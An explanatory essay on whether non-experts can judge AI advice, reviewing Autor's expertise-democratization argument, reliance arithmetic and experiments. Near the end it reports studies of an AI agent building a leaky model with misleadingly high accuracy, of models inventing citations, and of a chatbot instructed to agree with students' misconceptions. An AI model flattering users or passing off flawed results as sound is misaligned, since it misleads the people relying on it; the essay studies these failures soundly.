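# Whether non-experts can judge AI advice well enough to act on it

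## The case for expert work by non-experts, and the objection to it

Expertise democratization is the claim that artificial intelligence lets people with less training do work that only experts could do before. A nurse might choose a treatment, or a clerk might draft a contract, with an AI system supplying knowledge that doctors and lawyers spend years acquiring. The verification objection holds that people who lack knowledge of a subject (domain knowledge) cannot tell good AI advice about it from bad, and so cannot safely act on it. Researchers can test much of this dispute by observing what happens when people have to decide whether to follow advice they could not have produced themselves.

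### Autor's argument

David Autor, a labor economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an influential version of the claim in his 2024 essay *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*. He argues that expertise earns higher pay when a task requires it and few people have it. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick decisions that prevent collisions, yet in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380, because controllers need years of training and most adults could quickly learn to be a crossing guard. Computers widened such pay gaps. They made information easier to get, which raised the value of deciding what to do with it, and people with college and graduate degrees did most of the deciding.

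Autor thinks AI could push the other way. Conventional software follows explicit rules, whereas AI learns from examples and can pick up some of the tacit judgment that professionals develop through practice. It could therefore help more workers make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. Those workers would have better jobs, and medical care and legal help would cost less. Autor presents this outcome as attainable but says it is not a forecast.

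Autor's case depends on workers having "necessary foundational training", which the abstract of the working-paper version, *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), calls "complementary knowledge". On this view, AI helps people apply expertise, and tools generally do not substitute for it. A nail gun, for example, saves a roofer time but is dangerous for a hobbyist. Autor also imagines replacing an old fuse box by following a YouTube video, without ever having touched electrical pliers. Sooner or later the box in the wall differs from the one in the video, and an amateur doesn't know how to improvise. Similarly, an experienced medical worker might well learn to use a new type of catheter with AI guidance, and an untrained adult might manage it too as long as nothing went wrong.

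The essay's main precedent is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number employed in the US nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000. This is good evidence that high-stakes decisions can move from one profession to another. It is weaker evidence about people with modest training, because a nursing qualification plus a master's degree is a lot of training, and the change also took new courses, a certification regime and a long fight with the doctors' lobby over what nurses may do. In a later interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor extended the idea to nurses' aides and X-ray technicians, who train for much less time. It is still an open question how much of a foundation people need.

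Autor's more recent work is also more guarded. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call technologies "expertise-leveling" when they let less expert workers take on tasks that others do now. They stress that such technologies produce losers as well as winners, and that the AI they favor would not let just anyone do anything without training. They illustrate the difference with several hypothetical tools for aircraft maintenance. An "Automator" directs the work so closely that "any kid with a screwdriver" could do it. An "Assistant" recommends tests and repairs to a trained technician, who has to bring experience to the job and, unlike the Automator's user, has to judge the tool's advice.

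### Tools that decide and tools that advise

In *A Better Way to Think About AI*, an essay for The Atlantic, Autor and Manyika (2025) draw the same distinction more generally. Automation tools, such as automatic transmissions, replace the user's expertise, so a driver never has to consider whether the gearbox has picked the right gear. Collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, are of little use without the user's expertise. They can also tolerate more error. Nobody would accept a transmission that sporadically failed to shift, but a stethoscope can be far from infallible and still help, because a doctor interprets what it picks up.

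AI can serve in either role, but they argue that it can't serve in both at once within the same task. They cite Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, as a warning. The autopilot disengaged when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and a startled crew with little recent practice at flying by hand put a flyable plane into a stall. They contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while the pilot keeps flying.

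A non-expert with a fallible AI adviser fits neither pattern. The advice is not reliable enough to depend on as one depends on a gearbox, and the user lacks the training that a stethoscope requires. Autor and Manyika write that novices often treat chatbots as oracles, struggle to spot inaccuracies and have no efficient way to check them, and that methodical fact-checking can use up the time the tool saved. They thus accept a good part of the objection to expert work by non-experts, even though one of them is among its best-known proponents.

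In some cases the difficulty hardly arises. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician measure a patient's blood oxygen. This once required a blood draw, a laboratory analysis and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician does not normally have to second-guess the reading. If an AI system became that dependable on some task, the worker's ability to evaluate its output would matter much less.

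### The verification objection

For advice that is good but fallible, the objection runs as follows.

1. The worker keeps the decision: the AI advises, and the worker chooses whether to act.
2. The AI is sometimes wrong.
3. Its wrong advice looks plausible, much like its right advice.
4. Telling the two apart takes the domain knowledge that the worker lacks.
5. The worker's check therefore adds little to the quality of the decision.

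Autor's argument depends on the worker making the decision. A worker who merely carries out instructions is back in the Automator case, and Acemoglu and colleagues expect pay for that job to fall. It is also undisputed that AI makes errors. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics teaching, compares generative AI with a calculator. A calculator is reliable within its domain and gives no answer outside it, whereas generative AI answers fluently across a whole subject without marking where its competence ends. Its step-by-step explanations help students when they are correct, but make its errors more plausible when they are not.

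In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people assessed used-car prices with help from an AI whose advice was right 75% of the time. A buyer who knows little about cars might ask a tool of that quality whether an asking price is fair. If the tool wrongly rates an inflated price as fair and the buyer pays it, that is over-reliance, following AI advice when it is wrong. If the tool rightly rates a price as fair but the buyer walks away because the car feels expensive, that is under-reliance, rejecting AI advice when it is right. A buyer who knew what mileage to expect at a given age, and what a repainted door can mean, would probably make both mistakes less often, even without being able to value a car unaided. Such knowledge is residual expertise, the domain knowledge a person still needs to act well on AI advice.

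Both mistakes are behaviors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments in this area, distinguishes them from trust, which is an attitude. It also points out that a user can do well by following a highly accurate system on every decision, without ever telling good advice from bad. So getting people to follow advice more often does not show that they judge it better. When Mishra and colleagues showed participants that the AI's photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, participants followed the advice more but became no better at catching its errors.

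Simple arithmetic shows how demanding a useful check is. Suppose the tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions about prices and gets 75 right. A buyer who always follows it is right 75 times. A buyer who rejects one answer in five at random throws out 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and ends up right only 65 times. Since right answers outnumber wrong ones three to one, rejecting advice pays only if the buyer is more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. For an AI that is right with probability *p*, the ratio has to exceed *p*/(1 − *p*). At 95% accuracy that comes to 19. Improvement in AI makes errors rarer, but it also raises the standard a person's check must meet before it does more good than harm. (If following a wrong answer costs more than rejecting a right one, a lower ratio will do.)

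One of the studies Autor cites in support of expertise democratization also supports the objection's conclusion. In an experiment with 453 college-educated professionals, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that ChatGPT sped up writing tasks and narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers. In his essay, Autor credits workers in such studies with applying their own judgment to the AI's drafts. His lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reproduce pages from the study that suggest otherwise. A third of the participants with access to ChatGPT reported submitting its first output unedited. Those who did edit spent about three minutes on it on average, and people who used ChatGPT got no higher grades than its raw output. The weaker writers gained a great deal, but their checking made no improvement that graders could detect. The tasks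 did not demand precise facts, so there was little for a check to catch. Still, the result shows that AI advice can leave a person better off even when that person's review of it adds almost nothing.

### A strong form and a weak form

Most of the disagreement is about how much knowledge checking takes. In the strong form of the objection, checking AI advice takes as much expertise as making the decision unaided. AI would then save no training wherever checking matters, and expertise democratization would fail for those decisions. In the weak form, checking takes some domain knowledge, but less than an expert has. Autor could accept the weak form without changing his position, because it amounts to the training condition. The remaining question is how much expertise a worker still needs, and whether they can acquire it in a week or only in several years.

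Osano gives a reason to expect that how well non-experts can judge AI advice varies by task. A student who could not have solved a differential equation can still check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. There is no such shortcut for deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve is the right model for a growth process. That takes nearly as much competence as building the model, and often more, because a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. Osano adds that the tasks for which AI is most useful tend to be the ones without an easy check. This argument comes from mathematics, where unusually clean checks exist, and it does not establish how many of a nurse's or a paralegal's decisions can be checked so easily.

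Using AI may also change how much a worker knows. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, a reply to Autor in *Issues in Science and Technology* from academics at Queen's University in Canada, warns that novices who lean on AI skip the struggle with methods and cases through which earlier professionals learned to question a result. If that is right, a worker could start with enough residual expertise and lose it, or never build it.

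### Three kinds of non-expert

"Non-expert" covers people in different positions. A layperson, such as the car buyer, has no training in the field. A worker from a nearby field, such as a nurse making a decision that doctors usually make, has part of the relevant knowledge. A weak performer works in the field but does it badly or has just started, like a new customer service agent or some of the small-business owners who received AI advice in a Kenyan experiment.

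Autor's thesis is mainly about people like the nurse, but some of the most encouraging evidence in the essay concerns weak performers. In one study, AI-suggested replies brought new customer service agents to the level of experienced ones in three months instead of ten. Those agents were doing a job they had been hired for, and they could quickly see from a customer's response that a reply had missed the point. A layperson weighing medical advice may have neither advantage. The nurse differs from both, and may sense that a recommendation is odd without being able to say what is wrong with it.

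General education is a poor proxy for the ability to judge AI advice. Autor's slides describe an experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina, in which AI access cut the performance gap between more and less educated people on a business problem by about 75%. Among participants who used the assistant, 70% of the less educated copied its output in full, compared with 60% of the more educated. The experiment measured the quality of what participants handed in, not whether they could have recognized a bad answer.

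The typical mistake may also differ between groups. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that experts tend to rely on AI too little and novices too much. Expert quiz players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed the benefit of AI help in 3.9% of opportunities and let it mislead them in 1.7%. In an experiment that Autor also discusses, radiologists frequently overrode confident AI predictions. An intervention that makes users more skeptical could therefore help a layperson but hurt a specialist. However, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices as participants, and only two used people with experience of the domain or of AI. Workers from a nearby field, on whom Autor's argument most depends, hardly appear in that literature.

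### What judging advice involves

Judging advice takes several skills. A worker has to spot errors, decide how far the advice should change any opinion they already have, and stay alert after a long run of sound recommendations. When an AI offers several suggestions at once, the worker has to choose which to act on. Once the results come in, the worker has to use them to decide whether to rely on the AI as much next time. Domain knowledge may matter a great deal for some of these skills and much less for others. For example, someone who cannot see why a treatment plan is mistaken may still notice that the patients on it are not getting better.

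## When acting on AI advice beats the alternatives

Instead of judging an AI's advice, a worker could simply ignore it or follow it every time. Judging it is worth the effort only if the results are better than both alternatives, and a person can easily do better than by ignoring the advice but worse than by always following it.

### Sorting the cases

Suppose the worker forms an opinion on each case before seeing the AI's. Both may be right, both may be wrong, or only one may be right. Advice can help in the *x* cases where only the AI is right and do harm in the *y* cases where only the worker is.

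How much good or harm depends on the switch rate, which is how often people who disagree with the AI change their answer to the AI's. Call it *s* when the AI is right and *t* when the AI is wrong and the worker was right. A perfect judge of advice would have an *s* of 100% and a *t* of zero. The number of right answers at the end is

both right + *x*·*s* + *y*·(1 − *t*)

This assumes that nobody drops an answer the AI agrees with, and that cases both the person and the AI got wrong stay wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the terms "relative AI-reliance" for *s* and "relative self-reliance" for 1 − *t*. Both measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply held the same view.

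A worker alone correctly answers the "both right" cases plus *y*. Subtracting that from the formula shows that advice beats working alone if *x*·*s* exceeds *y*·*t*, meaning the advice removes more mistakes than it introduces. Always following the AI gets the "both right" cases plus *x*, so the worker's judgment beats always following if *y*·(1 − *t*) exceeds *x*·(1 − *s*). This happens when the worker rejects more wrong AI answers than right ones.

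### A non-expert and an expert

Here are two invented workers with 1,000 cases each and an AI that is right in 800 of them.

| | Non-expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 500 | 700 |
| Only the AI right (*x*) | 300 | 100 |
| Only the worker right (*y*) | 60 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 140 | 50 |
| Switch rate when the AI is right (*s*) | 80% | 60% |
| Switch rate when the AI is wrong (*t*) | 70% | 20% |
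| **Right when working alone** | 560 | 850 |
| **Right when always following the AI** | 800 | 800 |
| **Right when judging the advice** | 758 | 880 |

The non-expert accepts 240 of the AI's 300 useful corrections and gives up 42 of the 60 right answers that the AI wrongly disputes. With the 500 questions that both get right, that makes 500 + 240 + 18 = 758 right answers, 198 more than the non-expert would get alone. But the AI is right in 60 of the 78 cases where the non-expert overrules it, and accepting its answer every time would give 800 right answers, 42 more than the non-expert gets by checking.

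The expert's total is 700 + 60 + 120 = 880, which beats both alternatives even though the expert rejected 40% of the useful corrections. Following the AI every time would have left the expert worse off than using no AI.

The AI is equally accurate in both examples, but the non-expert has to be much better than the expert at telling wrong advice from right for judging to beat following. Judging wins only if the worker is more than *x*/*y* times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice, counting only the cases where only the worker or only the AI is right. The non-expert would have to be more than 5 times as likely, but is only 1.5 times as likely (30% against 20%). The expert has to be more than two-thirds as likely, and is twice as likely. Domain knowledge therefore gives the worker more right answers to fall back on, and it may also help the worker recognize when to fall back on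 them.

The verification objection is partly right about this non-expert. Checking the advice does more harm than good, but acting on the advice is still much better than acting without it.

### What experiments find on average

In experiments, people with AI advice have sometimes done better than either people or the AI alone, and sometimes worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes a study that used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

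Those examples come from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

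Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. Stubbornness could also explain part of the pattern, because someone who mostly sticks to a first answer loses little when those answers are better than the AI's and a lot when they are worse.

Most of the AI in that analysis was not generative. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. It covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis, and its results are similar. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (an effect size of 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments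 never measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without outliers. Results also vary enormously between experiments, so neither average is a good guide to a particular job. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this finding is exploratory and the experiments also differed in other ways. Better AI is unlikely to make the negative average positive, because it also raises the standard that a person's check has to meet.

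Evidence from medicine is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies. Its estimate for diagnostic accuracy rests on two of them and is compatible with almost anything from a large harm to a huge benefit. Clinicians with a language model did not always beat the model alone. Of 67 diagnostic studies in the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did by itself. The other 31 can show whether the advice helped, but not whether the clinicians' judgment added anything to it.

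### Telling advice apart and being ready to accept it

People who follow AI advice equally often can get very different results. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. If the person overrules the AI exactly when it is wrong, every decision is right, but if they overrule it only when it is right, accuracy drops to a third.

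Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, separates these two things. The gap between *s* and *t* reflects how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and their overall level reflects how ready the person is to accept advice of any quality. The invented non-expert accepts most advice and can barely tell right from wrong, while the expert accepts less and is much better at telling them apart.

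*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimated both for ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting deepfakes. The AI was right and the person wrong in 21% of cases, and people switched in only 34% of those. The AI was wrong and the person right in 13% of cases, and people switched in 20% of those. For four of the datasets, the switch rates had to be inferred by comparing different groups of people. Putting these averages into the formula gives an accuracy of about 69% for people alone, 74% for people with advice and 77% for the AI. On the standard measure of discrimination, these people score about 0.4, only slightly above the invented non-expert's 0.3, while the expert scores 1.1. Unlike the non-expert, though, they were reluctant to change their minds.

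People can vary a lot in how readily they accept AI advice, even when none of it is bad. In the experiment on financial decisions in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, every recommendation was sound. Among participants whose AI always gave advice, those who rated their own expertise lower accepted 73.4% of the recommendations in the final tasks, and those who rated it highly accepted 38.2%. The experiment could not show whether the first group, who look better at using AI, would have turned down a bad recommendation.

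In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the shortfall from ideal performance into the loss from accepting too much or too little advice and the loss from accepting the wrong pieces of it. They reanalyzed an experiment with questions from a law school admission test, in which the original researchers had blamed over-reliance. Participants did accept too much advice, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from failing to tell good advice from bad, so telling them to be more skeptical would not have helped much. In a hotel-review experiment, the AI outperformed participants by so much that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering their opinions.

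### When some errors cost more than others

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that each mistake the AI introduces does *L* times as much harm as each mistake it removes. This could happen if unaided workers' errors tend to be needless tests, while the AI's tend to be missed illnesses. Advice then beats working alone if *x*·*s* exceeds *L*·*y*·*t*, and judging the advice beats always following it if *L*·*y*·(1 − *t*) exceeds *x*·(1 − *s*).

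When *L* is between 3.3 and 5.7, even the non-expert in the table, who judges advice poorly, does better by checking the AI's answers than by always following or always ignoring them. Above 3.3, the 18 errors the check catches outweigh the 60 good answers it rejects. Above 5.7, ignoring the AI is best. A check that lowers accuracy can therefore be worth keeping if it stops a few very harmful mistakes, although the range in which that holds is fairly narrow here.

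### The cost of checking

Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search for an error that may be in the AI's draft. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes *R* minutes, and missing it wastes *c* minutes later. Checking saves time only if the AI's error rate is above κ/(*c* − *R*). If κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 and *c* is 600, that threshold is about 0.85%.

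When the AI's error rate is above the threshold, a worker who checks for the ideal length of time lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts, no matter how high that rate is. A more accurate AI saves this worker time but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold.

Domain knowledge enters the model through κ. If a non-expert needs 50 minutes on average to find an error instead of 5, the threshold rises to about 8.5%. When the AI errs in 10% of drafts, the non-expert should ideally check for about 8 minutes, compared with 12 for the faster worker, and will miss ten times as many errors. Even this may overstate how well non-experts can check, since the model assumes that anyone who looks long enough will recognize the error.

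The person who checks AI output often doesn't bear the losses from its errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs effort against a personal penalty for failure, while the employer bears a separate loss. Workers who are bad at checking may then rationally hand the whole task to the AI and check little or nothing, even where the employer would have been better off without the AI. Small differences in checking ability can move a worker from one way of working to another. These results are theoretical, but they show that careless checking need not come from laziness or misplaced trust.

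*The Checking Problem* (2026) advises regulated firms to use AI where checking an output takes much less effort than producing it, as in extracting set items of information from documents. It advises against using AI for work that depends heavily on judgment, where checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding. This is sound advice for a firm whose staff could do the work themselves. It applies less well to non-experts, who could decide unaided with little effort but would often be wrong.

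### Referring a case to an expert

A worker who can't settle a disagreement with the AI might pass it to someone who can. If the cases in the table are yes-or-no questions, the non-expert and the AI disagree in 360 of them. An expert who got 85% of those right would bring the total number of right answers to 806, compared with 758 when the non-expert decides. The 360 consultations would therefore add 48 right answers, or one for every seven or eight consultations. If the expert got less than 83% right, following the AI would be more accurate and require no consultations.

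Disagreements may well be harder than ordinary cases, so an expert's usual accuracy could be misleading about how well they would settle them. Berger and colleagues simulated a system in which a second person settled disagreements without seeing the AI's advice. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people received the advice directly. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

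### When there is no expert

In the example, an expert working alone gets 850 cases right, and a non-expert with AI gets 758. If the expert has time for every case, replacing them with the non-expert and AI is a mistake, at least for accuracy. But democratizing expertise is largely about people and places that experts do not reach. If the expert can take only some of the cases and an unaided non-expert handles the rest, the expert would have to take about 68% of all cases for the pair to match the non-expert with AI.

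*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that physicians who were not stroke specialists raised their share of correct treatment decisions from 60% to about 85% with support from a language model system. For a hospital with no stroke specialist on duty, the 60% is the relevant baseline. A layperson or a nurse's aide might not gain as much as these trained physicians did.

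Always following the AI may not be possible. In medicine, someone has to examine the patient, and the law may require a person to make the decision. A worker whose checks make decisions slightly worse than the AI's advice alone can then still be the best option, although it would make sense to train that worker to overrule the AI less often.

If the alternative is no service at all, the number of right answers is not enough to show that acting on AI advice is better. An untreated patient gets no benefit but also avoids the harm of a wrong treatment. The non-expert's 242 wrong decisions then matter as much as the 758 right ones, and it is much safer to start with advice about a mild rash than with advice about a drug that has dangerous side effects.

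Checking AI advice also tends to be harder where experts are scarce. *Alignment Debt* (2025) lists patchy internet, expensive mobile data and a lack of local reference sources among the reasons AI answers are slow and difficult to verify in poorer settings. The people who would gain the most from AI advice may therefore have the fewest ways to find out when it is wrong.

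## Why AI errors are hard to spot without domain knowledge

The verification objection depends on the claim that telling right advice from wrong requires the knowledge the worker lacks. Long before people could ask chatbots for advice, psychologists made a similar claim about how people judge each other's work.

### Producing an answer and recognizing one

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that recognizing a correct judgment takes the same knowledge as making one. Grammar was one of their examples. Someone who doesn't know when to write "whom" will not notice when another person gets it wrong.

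"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (1999) is best known for finding that people who do badly on a test greatly overestimate how well they did. It also tested how well they judge other people's answers, which bears more directly on advice. After 84 Cornell students took a 20-question grammar test, the researchers invited back 17 from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter to mark five classmates' tests. The top students' marks had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom students' marks. Over the five tests, the bottom students' marks were off by a total of 17.4 questions on average, and the top students' by 9.2.

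One way to mark a test is to compare each answer with your own. Students in the bottom quarter had answered only 46% of the questions correctly, so a typical student in that group who rejected every answer that differed from their own would reject 54% of the correct ones. For the top quarter, the figure would be 18%. Similarly, a worker who checks AI advice by solving the problem again, and keeps their own answer whenever the two differ, ends up with the same answers they would have given without the AI, so the advice can help only if they have another way to check it.

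The weak students had some ability to tell good tests from bad, since 0.37 is well above zero. The groups were small, but this result fits the weak form of the objection better than the strong form.

Critics have mostly attacked the famous finding that low scorers overestimate their own performance. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) traced it to two ordinary facts: most people think they are better than average, and imprecise estimates tend to fall closer to the middle than the true values do. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, add that someone who scores near zero has almost no room to guess too low. Their statistical model, which includes this limit and random errors but no psychological explanation, closely fitted the grade predictions of 665 students in Moscow.

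Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, replies that the pattern survives when researchers use one measure to sort people by skill and another to score their self-assessments. He also cites a resuscitation class in which 36 of 95 medical students failed. Only three of the 36 realized they had failed at the time, and 17 did after watching a video of themselves. This dispute is about how people rate their own performance, so it hardly affects the marking experiment, which compared the marks students gave with other people's real scores.

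Dunning also notes that some people, when asked what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5% compound interest, confidently answer £200 because they assume the money grows by £5 every year. The right answer is about £265. Someone with this misconception would think a correct answer from an AI was wrong and an answer of £200 was right, while someone with no idea how compound interest works would at least know they were unsure.

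### Errors that look like competent work

People who lack an expert's knowledge often judge the expert partly by surface signs. A client who knows no law can still notice that a lawyer's letter is full of typos or gets the client's name wrong. These signs are useful because careless or ignorant people tend to leave several of them. Language models have largely removed them, since their wrong answers are usually as fluent as their right ones.

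In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists examined AI answers about their own papers. One question was about "BVI noise", where BVI stands for blade vortex interaction. The model expanded it as "Boundary Value Problem" and coherently explained the wrong thing. Asked what a diffractive optic is, it listed processes such as reflection, refraction and absorption, which are not how such a device works. An optics specialist saw the problem at once, but to most other people the list would sound like reasonable physics.

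Omissions are even harder to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Some answers ignored an entire section of a paper, or left out one of the papers when the question was about several. One scientist worried that readers would never notice the omissions unless they had read the papers closely.

This study used Mixtral, a small open model that was already old when the paper came out, so the examples show what AI errors look like but not how common they are now.

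Even experts in the study missed some errors at first. Ten NASA scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience began by looking for errors without guidance. All ten noticed places where the model had misinterpreted their work, but only one set out to check the citations, even though the model was prone to inventing author names, journals and page numbers. When the scientists then used a checklist, several more found citation errors (five according to the paper's text, eight according to its summary table).

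A citation is one of the few things in such an answer that a layperson could check, by looking it up. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists skipped this step because it was tedious and because they did not know that language models often invent references. If so, checking AI output takes both knowledge of the subject and some knowledge of how AI fails, which even experts in the subject may lack.

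### When checking is easier than doing

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051 takes one multiplication. Programmers rely on this when they write tests, which run code on inputs whose correct output is already known. A shop owner who can't program could similarly test an AI-written spreadsheet formula on a month of sales they have already added up by hand. The strong form of the objection is false for tasks like these, as it is for Osano's students, who check a solution by substituting it into the equation.

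A test covers only what somebody thought to test. A formula that an AI writes for a shop owner might be right for March and wrong for the first month with a refund. The owner would probably think to test refunds, but might not think of a change in the sales tax. Domain knowledge is still needed to choose the tests, but it is easier to share in this form, because an expert can write a good set once and many non-experts can use it without understanding why each test is there.

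Users also need to know what the number on the screen measures. In one recent experiment, a score that seemed to show the AI's work was excellent actually indicated that it was worthless.

### Twenty professionals and a missing record

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, observed 20 professionals at a large technology company as each did the same data science task with an AI agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. There were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each had to build a prototype model that predicts which employees will leave a company, and present it in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and explanation. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, which gave applicants several days and no AI. The participants had 30 minutes with the agent and thought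 aloud as they worked.

The dataset described how employees spent their working time but did not record who had left. Participants learned this from the instructions, and dealing with it was part of the task. A model can't learn to predict departures from data that contains none, so the participants needed a stand-in for the missing record. When the researchers simply gave the agent the instructions, it built the stand-in from the same information it then used to make predictions. This mistake is a form of label leakage, in which the answer a model is supposed to predict is already hidden in its input.

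Suppose an AI agent assumes that employees who are about to quit withdraw from meetings, so it marks every employee with fewer than five hours of meetings a week as having left.

| Employee | Hours of meetings | Hours of email | "Left" under the agent's rule | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 9 | Yes | Unknown |
| Ben | 12 | 4 | No | Unknown |
| Chloe | 4 | 6 | Yes | Unknown |
| Dev | 8 | 11 | No | Unknown |

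The agent then trains a model to predict the fourth column from the second and third. The model quickly learns that people with fewer than five hours of meetings "left", and it gets almost every case right. But it has only recovered the agent's own rule, so its accuracy is not evidence about who quits. If the agent had marked the people with the most meetings as having left, the model would have been just as accurate.

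In the researchers' trials, models built this way had a reported accuracy of about 90% or more. A manager might take this as proof that the prototype works, but a data scientist has reason to be suspicious, because it is hard to predict who will quit a job.

Fifteen of the 20 participants handed in a notebook with a trained model. Eleven of those models had label leakage, meaning their inputs contained information about the answer they were supposed to predict, and none of the 11 participants noticed. Ma and colleagues had classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on self-rated data science experience and skills. Only two participants, both data scientists in the expert group, recognized this problem or deliberately avoided it.

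Afterwards, the researchers asked participants what kind of model they had built, what the stand-in consisted of, what information the predictions used, whether the original data recorded departures, and whether the model had leakage. Experts averaged 51% on these questions and novices 22%. Among participants who got far enough to answer, four of seven experts and one of ten novices could explain what information their model used.

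The novices tried to check or understand the agent's work, but none of their methods made up for the missing knowledge within half an hour. One had several agents criticize each other's work. A designer asked the agent whether the notebook met all the requirements, and it did contain every required part. Both handed in complete notebooks, but neither caught the leakage. Another designer read through the output but admitted that she could not "really pick out issues". A third spent the session asking the agent about the underlying concepts, built almost nothing, and could not recall the specifics afterwards.

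Understanding the work also took time away from finishing it. On average, the seven participants who understood their work best completed 30% of the task, while the other eleven whom the researchers could score completed 76%. An employer who saw only the notebooks might well have preferred the second group.

Expertise affected people's understanding of their work more than the work itself. Four of the six experts who trained a model had data leakage in it, compared with seven of the nine novices. Three of the eight experts still scored zero on the questions about their own work. One data scientist with more than ten years' experience handed the task to three sub-agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result, a lapse of attention that more knowledge would not have prevented.

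In a separate exercise, participants criticized a flawed analysis without help from AI. About 70% objected to excluding employees who did not use the software in question. But nobody, not even the data scientists, noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the correlations in the output were practically zero. Participants could find the first flaw by reading the text, but to find the second they had to compare the text with the numbers.

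These results come from 20 people at one company who did one task under time pressure and rated their own expertise. The groups were small and the scores varied widely, so chance could account for part of the gap in understanding. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test. They also chose a task that the agent tends to get wrong and that has no easy check, so 11 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often AI-assisted analysis fails in general. Because nobody did the main task without AI, the study can't show whether the novices would have done better or worse alone, though most of the designers would presumably have produced nothing usable.

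Someone without training in data science could have caught the error. Most people can understand label leakage after a few minutes' explanation. The novices lacked the habit of asking where the "left" column came from, and perhaps a sense of what accuracy is plausible for such a model. This is domain knowledge, but it is a small part of what a data scientist knows.

### Advice that agrees with the user's mistakes

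A worker who doubts a piece of advice may ask the AI about their own theory. This is only useful if the AI would disagree with a bad theory. Chatbots have a known tendency to agree with users even when the users are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested how much harm this does. They asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two badly performing models, each with four planted errors. Every student used a flattering chatbot for one model and a more candid one for the other. Both ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers had instructed the flattering one to go along with the student's misconceptions.

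Students improved their models by an average of 49.3% with the candid chatbot and 4.8% with the flattering one, on a scale where 0% is the broken model and 100% is the model with every planted error fixed. The 4.8% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students brought a similar number of misconceptions to each chatbot and relied on each about equally often, but the chatbots' responses differed. One student, who said "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," asked the flattering chatbot about an irrelevant idea, received code for it, and spent the rest of the exchange trying to get the code to run.

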